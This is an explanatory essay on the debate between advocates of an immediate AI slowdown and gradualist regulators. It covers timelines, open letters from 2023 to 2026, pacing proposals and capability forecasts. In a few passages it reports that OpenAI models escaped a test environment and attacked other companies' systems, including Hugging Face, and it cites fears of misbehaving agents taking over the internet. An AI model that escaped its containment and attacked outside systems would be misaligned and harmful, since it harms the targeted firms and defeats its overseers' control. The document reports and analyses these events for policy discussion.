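# Slow AI Now or Regulate It Gradually: How the Two Risk Arguments Compare

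## The two positions and the timing questions that divide them

People who agree that advanced artificial intelligence carries serious risks disagree about how soon governments should restrict it. Slowdown advocates want to stop or slow development of the most capable systems now or very soon, because they think it is moving faster than safety research and public oversight. Gradualists want to start with light requirements, such as publishing safety tests and reporting accidents, and add stricter rules as evidence of harm or dangerous capability accumulates. The dispute reached a wide public in 2023 with the first open letter calling for a pause. It intensified in 2026, when AI systems were doing much of the work of building their successors and a group of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked other companies' computers.

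The two positions differ largely over timing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (August 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi, attributes most sincere disagreements about AI policy to different expectations of how fast AI will progress and what future systems will be able to do. Similarly, the journalist Derek Thompson argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that the most urgent policy arguments depend on whether AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the car, or something that will improve itself beyond any precedent.

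### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors with little human input. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on. Anthropic did not regard this as full self-improvement.

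Takeoff is the period between AI automating AI research and AI far surpassing human experts. It might last months in a fast takeoff and many years in a slow one.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and governments. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes it from two earlier stages. Invention produces a method or capability, such as a large language model, and innovation turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion comes after both, as people adopt the product and adapt their work to it. A laboratory can therefore have a very capable model while most offices work much as before.

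A pause halts the development of more capable models, for a set period or until some condition holds. Pacing only limits how fast frontier capabilities improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to take enough time to align their models (to make the models' behaviour match human intentions) and outside evaluators to confirm the result, but he says he does not want training to halt. Some supporters of pacing expect faster progress than its opponents do. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom TheZvi quotes, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than that of mid-2026.

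### Slowdown advocates

The best-known slowdown advocates fear human extinction. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if companies built superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) with anything like current techniques, it would kill everyone. If they are right, no available safeguard is good enough, and the only safe policy is not to build it.

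Others who share the fear propose different limits. The campaign group PauseAI wants a verifiable global pause on training any system at or beyond the current state of the art, according to Longterm Wiki. In a 2025 statement reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the Future of Life Institute asks for a ban only on superintelligence, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. That ban would leave much of today's development alone, whereas PauseAI's pause would take effect immediately. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario "AI 2027", proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

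Supporters of a pause also disagree about when it should start. Some would wait until AI reaches human level, because they think it is not catastrophically dangerous before then and that human-level systems could help with safety research. Dickens (2026) rejects this in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* and wants to pause as soon as possible.

Another group objects to what AI companies are already doing. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, frames AI in *A Roadmap for Action* as a fight about power rather than progress, and wants campaigners to show how the industry works against ordinary people's interests. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety concerns from extinction claims that she regards as unsubstantiated. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, also focuses on present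 harms and the companies responsible for them. These organisations are only loosely slowdown advocates. They want companies restrained soon, but they do not share the forecasts behind PauseAI's campaign, and a ban on superintelligence alone would do little to address their complaints.

The consumer group Public Citizen draws on both lines of argument. In November 2026, it and three other nonprofits asked a California court to stop five leading companies from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups cite past cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, and the companies' own statements that their technology might one day destroy humanity.

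If it turned out that superintelligence was fifty years away, the extinction argument would lose most of its urgency. AI Now's would lose none.

### Gradualists

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor are the most prominent gradualists. Their central claim, made in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when laboratories develop it. In their view, a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects on society, and policymakers can intervene at many points along it, so the speed of development matters less. They reject fast takeoff and think the most important limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, where a model cannot remove them by improving itself.

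Kapoor and Narayanan want government to build resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, whatever the source. Examples in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, include better screening of orders for synthetic biological material and AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They also support transparency rules and audits. They resist "extraordinary" intervention, a label they apply by degrees. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts activity because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They do not rule such measures out, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they demand.

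Other gradualists work on what early rules should look like. Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that policy should rest on evidence and help produce it. This points towards transparency-first regulation, in which developers disclose risks and incidents before governments impose binding limits. Disclosure places a relatively small burden on developers, and regulators learn from it what a stricter law would need to target.

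Supporters of if-then commitments try to settle in advance what should trigger action. A developer promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, once a model shows a stated capability. The idea had wide support early on. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The approach is gradualist because developers don't have to act until a test detects the capability, but advocates of a slowdown can use it too. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders quoted such promises back to Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, declared that AI had reached the critical threshold, and told the companies to pause. He and the companies disagreed about whether the condition for pausing had been met.

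Both positions differ from opposing new rules altogether. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said "we don't need any new laws", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that each company already has the incentive and the responsibility to train its models safely. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports their remarks alongside those of executives who back a coordinated slowdown. Rejecting a pause is a narrower stance than that of Huang and Zuckerberg. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected one because he expected China to carry on regardless, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), but a person could accept that argument and still want mandatory testing. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose tight restrictions on releasing models but want more public spending and more oversight than Huang would accept.

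### Four questions about time

*When will dangerous capability arrive?* Estimates vary partly because people are forecasting different things. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark puts a 60% chance on recursive self-improvement by 2028, Thompson reports. A simple model by METR, an independent evaluator, projects that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Progress think tank. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over much of the internet. Sceptics tend to dispute the pace of AI progress more than its direction. The philosopher Dan Williams, himself a sceptic, concedes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the strongest sceptical arguments show at most that believers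 in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale.

*How long will pass between a clear warning and serious harm?* Slow diffusion is a much stronger reason to expect a long interval for harm to jobs than for cyberattacks because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker does not need to wait for firms to reorganise their work around AI. The outcome of cyberattacks depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Kapoor and Narayanan also estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, and they conclude that restrictions gain little time and that governments should spend on defences. A slowdown advocate can take the same short gap as a reason to hold the frontier back. If AI research becomes largely automatic, the interval between warning and harm may shrink further, and Fist and Khan cannot rule out large jumps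 in capability every week or even every day.

*How long do rules take to make and enforce?* The two sides roughly agree on how slow ordinary legislation is, but they disagree about the remedy. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), estimates that Congress can take several years to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan blame the federal government's slowness on veto points that have accumulated over decades. An executive order is quicker than a statute, but Kapoor and Narayanan distrust it because it avoids democratic checks, and they would rather repair the normal process. AI Now's directors, Kak and Myers West, suspect that some of the slowness is deliberate. They called the nine closed-door "insight forums" on AI a stalling tactic that took the place of enforceable law.

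*How quickly can safety work reduce the danger?* The value of a delay depends on what researchers and institutions do with it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to show the failures that matter. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares would find that far too hopeful. Much of the work Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, such as biosecurity screening, can begin without slowing AI.

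People who agree about the risk can still need different policies if they disagree about timing. Suppose two legislators agree that a certain kind of AI system has a one-in-ten chance of causing catastrophe if it appears before binding safeguards do, and that a safeguards law takes three years to pass and enforce. The first expects the system in two years. Even if drafting starts today, the system would run without safeguards for a year, so this legislator needs either something faster than ordinary legislation or at least a year's delay in the technology. The second expects the system in twenty years, which leaves seventeen years more than the law requires. On that forecast, a pause now would give up real benefits for very little, and disclosure rules and research are the sensible way to start.

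Even when the expected harm is distant, the second legislator can still act too late. If this legislator waits for a clear sign of danger and it comes in year nineteen, the three-year law takes effect in year twenty-two, two years late. Waiting for evidence works only if the warning precedes the harm by at least the time needed to make the law. The first legislator's one-year delay may also be too short. If researchers need five years to find out which safeguards work, the law will be ready on schedule but there will be no reliable safeguards for it to require. The legislator must then choose between a much longer halt and accepting the risk.

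Published risk estimates often combine the size of a risk with its timing. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at above 10% "within the next decade". Someone who thinks superintelligence is just as deadly but expects it in 2060 would give a far lower figure for the same ten years.

Several prominent people moved between the positions in 2026, so the labels describe arguments better than people. Amodei came out for pacing in September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had long been a leading proponent of acceleration. After his company's models attacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, he said it might be necessary to pace development so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, Mowshowitz was not yet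 ready to say that a laboratory should stop on its own, but he was much less sure of that position than he had been two weeks earlier. Thompson holds parts of both views. He accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why AI will change the labour market slowly, but he thinks AI's dangers may justify the extraordinary restrictions that they oppose.

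## What each side has asked governments and companies to do since 2023

Since 2023 both sides have made their demands in short public statements, many of them open for signature. The exact wording matters because a person can ask for the means to slow AI development without wanting anyone to slow it yet. Some news reports have missed this difference.

### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

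The first large appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). On 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the institute called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause training of any model more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check.

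Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. A gradualist would not object to much of the letter, including its list of longer-term measures, such as new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

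The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the institute now counts 31,810 signatures. The companies did not pause, and anyone could see this because the institute had named a model and a minimum length for the pause. Research continued, and current systems are substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

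Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that requested no particular action. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also signed and later helped to write gradualist statements.

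The sentence didn't change any rules, but later campaigns could build on it. Three years later, at least a dozen of its signatories, including Amodei and Song, signed an appeal for the tools to slow AI development.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on superintelligence that would end only with broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. This request covered less of the technology than the institute's earlier one but could last much longer. The institute did not specify who should impose the ban or how to measure consensus or support.

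The Future of Life Institute listed eight Nobel laureates among the statement's signatories, along with the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The statement's website gave a total of 71,390 signatures in July 2026, but the institute's main site lists 134,015.

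Researchers have since proposed how such a prohibition might work in practice. The companies continued their work, and in June 2026 OpenAI still listed an automated AI researcher among its three main goals.

### Requests for evidence first

The main gradualist appeal, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), came out on 24 September 2024, during a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. The seventeen researchers who wrote it, most of them at American universities, described their approach as a third way between strong regulation aimed at extreme risks and no regulation at all. They argued that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard if policymakers wanted "highly committal policy". They feared that major legislation could do more harm than good if its drafters did not understand the risks.

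The gradualists asked for research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what existing tools such as search engines make possible. They also wanted more transparency from developers, better technical defences and less division among researchers. Because they expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future, they wanted an early-warning system as soon as possible, combining laboratory tests with reports of real harm.

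Their most specific proposal was a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. They set four milestones:

1. a classification of the risks
2. research on the marginal risk in each category
3. a classification of possible policies
4. the blueprint itself

None of the milestones had a date.

Critics noticed that opponents of new rules were using similar language. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the seventeen alongside Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted to keep existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risks.

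Five days after the statement appeared, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He asked Fei-Fei Li, one of the seventeen, to help the state design workable safeguards with Cuéllar and the Berkeley computer scientist Jennifer Chayes. The law California passed in 2025 relies mainly on disclosure, much as the seventeen had recommended, though their statement was at most one influence among several.

In July 2025 all seventeen, joined by Chayes, Cuéllar and Scott Singer, published a longer set of recommendations in *Science*. They now warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty to hold off regulation, and they told policymakers not to stay idle while evidence was thin. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release and collect reports of harm afterwards, that large developers disclose their safety practices to the public as well as to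 officials, and that researchers who probe models in good faith have legal protection. They also endorsed if-then protocols as common ground for people who disagree about when the evidence will arrive.

In 2026 the requests closest to theirs came from other groups. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), issued on 3 June, proposed a national framework based on existing state safety laws, a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the federal body that evaluates AI models), and a government-wide resilience plan. On 13 July more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives released "We Must Act Now". According to the law firm CMS (2026), they urged governments and businesses to prepare at once for an economic change that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. They did not ask anyone to restrict AI development.

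### Requests for the ability to slow down

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark mostly describe how much AI research AI already does. They also argue that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development so that safety research and social institutions can keep up. Anthropic committed its research institute to helping build the systems that would make a slowdown credible. It also said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

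That pledge depends on a demanding condition. Favaro and Clark wanted several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another. They pointed out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that the verification systems for nuclear arms treaties took decades to build. A credible pause would also need agreement on what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and they left all three questions open.

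Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* blurred the proposal by reporting that Anthropic favoured "unilaterally tapping the brakes". Favaro and Clark had written that one laboratory stopping alone would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic really wanted to slow down and gave a coordinated slowdown "zero chance".

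OpenAI followed within days. On 3 June it had argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. On 8 June Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called in *Built for broad benefit* for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects, partly to make coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed". OpenAI was also trying to automate AI research, and so to speed up the development that might need slowing. In the same memo, Altman and Pachocki said they were doing this because they believed researchers would need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment.

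Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public that month, as Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* noted, and some observers questioned their motives. Altman added detail in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he wanted a US-led forum to agree standards and assess risks. Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology, an incentive that Anthropic's proposal lacked.

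### What "Pacing the Frontier" requests

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck. The employees warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone and nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, both technical and governmental.

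The signatories did not ask any company to slow down in July 2026. They did not specify what capability should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last or what condition should end it, and they made no commitments of their own. Their request covers only automated AI development, not ordinary uses of AI in offices or hospitals. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) described the request in the same way. But ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

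The mistake is easy to understand, because some of the signatories who agreed on building the tools also want a slowdown soon. David Clyde of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, by contrast, did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google worried that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one.

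In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) reported a first-day total of 1,134 signatories. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), who copied the list that evening, counted 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Nearly half, 533, worked at Anthropic, while 330 worked at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By 30 July the count was 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and by 4 August it was above 1,300.

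In TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Andrew Trask estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. The estimates are rough because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. They included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders, Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously missing.

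Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement once it was public. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The signatures are good evidence that many employees are worried about speed, but weaker evidence that staff were pushing reluctant employers, since two of the largest employers agreed with the request and one helped draft it.

### Gradualists who signed

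Dawn Song is the clearest link between the two camps. She signed the extinction statement in 2023, helped write both the 2024 evidence statement and the *Science* article, and by July 2026 was a vice-president of AI research at Meta. In her comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, she called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need. She signed because she believed governments could not safely invent such a measure during a crisis. She wrote that any framework should avoid arbitrary thresholds and rest on rigorous measurements of risk, and that using it would require broad international consensus.

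Song kept the evidentiary standard of 2024 and applied it to the decision to slow down. Building the means to slow down seemed to her to need much less proof. Most of her sixteen co-authors worked at universities, and the statement was for company employees, so we can infer little about their views on it from the absence of their names.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave reasons similar to Song's, though he did not help write the evidence statements. He did not know whether or when AI development would need to slow down, but he thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing it. He also thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with.

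Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, proposed starting with stronger domestic transparency about frontier training, the pace of progress and the safeguards in use, an approach many gradualists would recognise. He argued that the public cannot make democratic decisions without this information. He did not think transparency could settle an international race, so he also wanted work on verifiable coordination to start urgently.

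### What followed

Some slowdown advocates thought the employees had asked for too little. Soares called the statement progress but also "softpedaling". He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. TheZvi agreed with that wording on the merits but thought the organisers would have lost many signatures by using the word "stop". Because the organisers asked only for groundwork, people who thought intervention was premature could still sign.

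Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the statement on 4 August. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he also demanded clear, mandatory rules for AI, which the employees had not demanded. Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that by 19 August OpenAI was slowing some of its frontier work over safety concerns. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed shortly before the employees published their statement, is a more likely cause than the statement. OpenAI has since promised to work with other frontier laboratories on voluntary standards, "with or without government support", and to argue for international agreement on when and how development should slow or stop.

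In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, issued on 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The five are state legislators who had sponsored safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, and one of them, Scott Wiener of California, had also written SB 1047. They wanted the companies to negotiate the framework together and independent third parties to be able to verify it. They said cooperation should continue until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability.

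The legislators appealed to the companies because they expected AI to move faster than government could, but they did not want the framework to replace laws. Five weeks earlier, the companies' employees had turned to the government because no company could slow down alone. Amodei published his case for pacing in the same month as the legislators' appeal, but he had already signed the employees' statement, so his position probably did not come from the legislators.

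### The requests compared

| Date and appeal | Signatories | Action requested | Who must act | Trigger | End of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, Future of Life Institute letter | 31,810, including Bengio and Musk | Pause training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if they do not act quickly | None: start immediately | After at least six months |
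| May 2023, Center for AI Safety statement | AI scientists and company heads | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Not specified | None | No restriction |
| September 2024, Bommasani and colleagues | 17 researchers | Study risks, increase transparency, write a blueprint of responses | Researchers and policymakers | Capabilities or harms that the blueprint would list | No immediate restriction |
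| July 2025, follow-up in *Science* | 20 researchers | Encourage testing, disclosure and monitoring of harm | Policymakers | If-then protocols still to be written | No immediate restriction |
| October 2025, Future of Life Institute statement | More than 70,000 | Prohibit development of superintelligence | Not specified | None: start immediately | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
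| 4 June 2026, Anthropic | Favaro and Clark, for the company | Build the means to verify a slowdown or pause | Developers and governments in several countries | Left open | Left open |
| 8 June 2026, Altman and Pachocki | The two authors, for OpenAI | Create an international body that could coordinate a slowdown | Not specified | "When needed" | Left open |
| 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* | More than 1,300 company employees | Develop tools for pacing automated AI development | US government, with other countries | Left open | No immediate restriction |
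| 3 September 2026, Bores and colleagues | 5 state legislators | Agree a verifiable pacing framework | Frontier laboratories | None: start immediately | When safety progress has demonstrably overtaken capability |

The requests for restraint changed from a fixed-length pause in 2023 to a ban with conditions in 2025, and then in mid-2026 to building the ability to slow down. The Future of Life Institute went from requesting a six-month pause to requesting a ban with no end date. The milder requests came from other people, many of whom worked for the companies that would have to slow down, so the change does not show one movement becoming more moderate. The state legislators then returned to asking for immediate action.

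Vaguer requests won more support inside the industry, but they are harder to enforce. The 2023 letter gave companies a clear threshold. Under the 2026 requests from companies and their employees, a government could spend years building tools for pacing AI development without having to decide when to use them.

The gradualists' blueprint could help with that, because it is meant to set out in advance which evidence should lead to which response. If researchers completed it, a slowdown could be one of the listed responses, triggered by a measured capability. Many slowdown advocates would still object that the evidence might come too late. But Song's comment suggests that at least one person who helped write the evidence statements would accept combining the two approaches if the measurements were good enough.

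## How fast AI will advance

In 2026 AI companies and their employees asked for the means to slow AI development, but did not say when anyone would need to use them. That depends on how fast AI improves, and two publications from April 2025 present opposing views. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, describes AI speeding up its own development until it far surpasses human experts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. By December 2026, measurements of AI's capabilities were closer to *AI 2027*, but AI's effects outside the companies that build it had appeared more slowly and much less evenly.

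### Two causal models

In *AI 2027* the decisive events happen inside AI companies:

1. AI becomes as good at coding as the best human programmers, which happens in March 2027 in the scenario. Better algorithms then arrive about four times as fast as they would without AI. The gain is no larger because people still choose the experiments and wait for computers to run them.
2. AI takes over the rest of the research, including the choice of experiments.
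3. The AI researchers design more capable successors, which do research faster still, and the cycle repeats.
4. By the end of 2027 the cycle has produced superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project defended this model in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The team expects progress to become extremely fast without a sudden jump. It argues that a company with superintelligence can use it to remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

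Kapoor and Narayanan begin with the stages described earlier: invention, innovation and diffusion. They add adoption, when a person or firm decides to start using a product. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention shortens only part of the process.

Real-world testing sets many of these limits. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself, which was possible because losing a simulated game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers could not safely make each round of driving much larger than the last. Tests can also miss problems that appear in use. Epic, a hospital software company, found its sepsis detector accurate in its own trials, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such safety worries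 to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

They say their argument would hold even if AI could invent new AI methods arbitrarily fast, but they doubt that it will. The number of AI research papers doubles in less than two years, yet one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of a decade. They point to an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in crowded fields.

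### What the authors dispute

The AI Futures Project does not accept that driving shows a limit on how fast AI can learn. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and argues that self-driving cars have taken two decades because current AI methods need so much data, while better methods may need less.

The two sides also look at different adopters. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistics. The AI Futures Project replies that these are the most cautious users and that the most aggressive ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to measure adoption by hours of use. By August 2024, 40% of American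 adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Either figure could be misleading. A doctor who consults a chatbot once a month counts as a user, and a consultation that takes almost no time can change an important decision. But national averages hardly matter in *AI 2027*, because the main adopters there are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face fewer obstacles to using their own models than almost anyone.

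In 2025 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, tried to find out which observations would settle the matter. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, she and Narayanan agreed that one test is whether skills transfer. If an AI trained on games, code and simulations could then handle messy real tasks, such as booking a flight, it would not need years of real-world practice. Narayanan said this would count against his claim that progress has a speed limit. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could shop reliably, even one too slow and expensive to sell.

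Cotra worried that AI companies would use AI almost entirely for AI research, so the rest of the world would notice little until very capable systems arrived all at once. Narayanan predicted gradual effects on the outside world whatever happened inside the companies. But when Cotra asked him to imagine internal records showing AI systems leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums, he said such evidence would substantially change his views. He supported giving outsiders access to such records.

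### Predictions the two sides share

In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together, wrote the first draft. The article defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and so can do virtually any human job faster and more cheaply. All five agree that AI behaves like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI arriving within a decade would not be normal at all.

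| Shared prediction | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may equal or beat human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website | End of 2029 | Undecided |
| Strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Before 2029 | Correct so far |
| The world will look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs | Early 2029 | Correct so far |
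| AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Early 2029 | In doubt |

Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports in its annual AI Index that models now reach near-maximum scores within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years. The prediction about new science faces the strongest counterevidence. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. A defender could answer that mathematics needs no laboratory, or that people chose the problems, but the prediction includes neither exception.

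Several of the other predictions are too cautious to distinguish between the two models. The authors said they would not be very surprised if AI failed at flight booking in 2029, so neither success nor failure would prove them wrong. They also disagree about what a saturated benchmark would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI can pass a programming test without being able to replace a programmer, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts this gap but considers it smaller, and treats some research engineering tests as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

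Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland considered strong AGI in 2027 plausible, but each thought it more likely than not to arrive later. When they published the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2028 and the other two gave 2031. By the time of the joint article, Kokotajlo had moved to 2030, Larsen to 2033 and Lifland to 2035.

### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times human experts on a range of software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and estimates the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent may finish much sooner than the expert, as METR's Joel Becker stressed in a talk summarised by AI Engineer.

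Since 2019 the horizon had doubled about every seven months. METR suspected from the start that progress had sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated estimates, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, though it notes that some of the change could be an artefact. A one-hour horizon would grow to about 3.3 hours in a year at the older rate and to roughly ten hours at the newer one.

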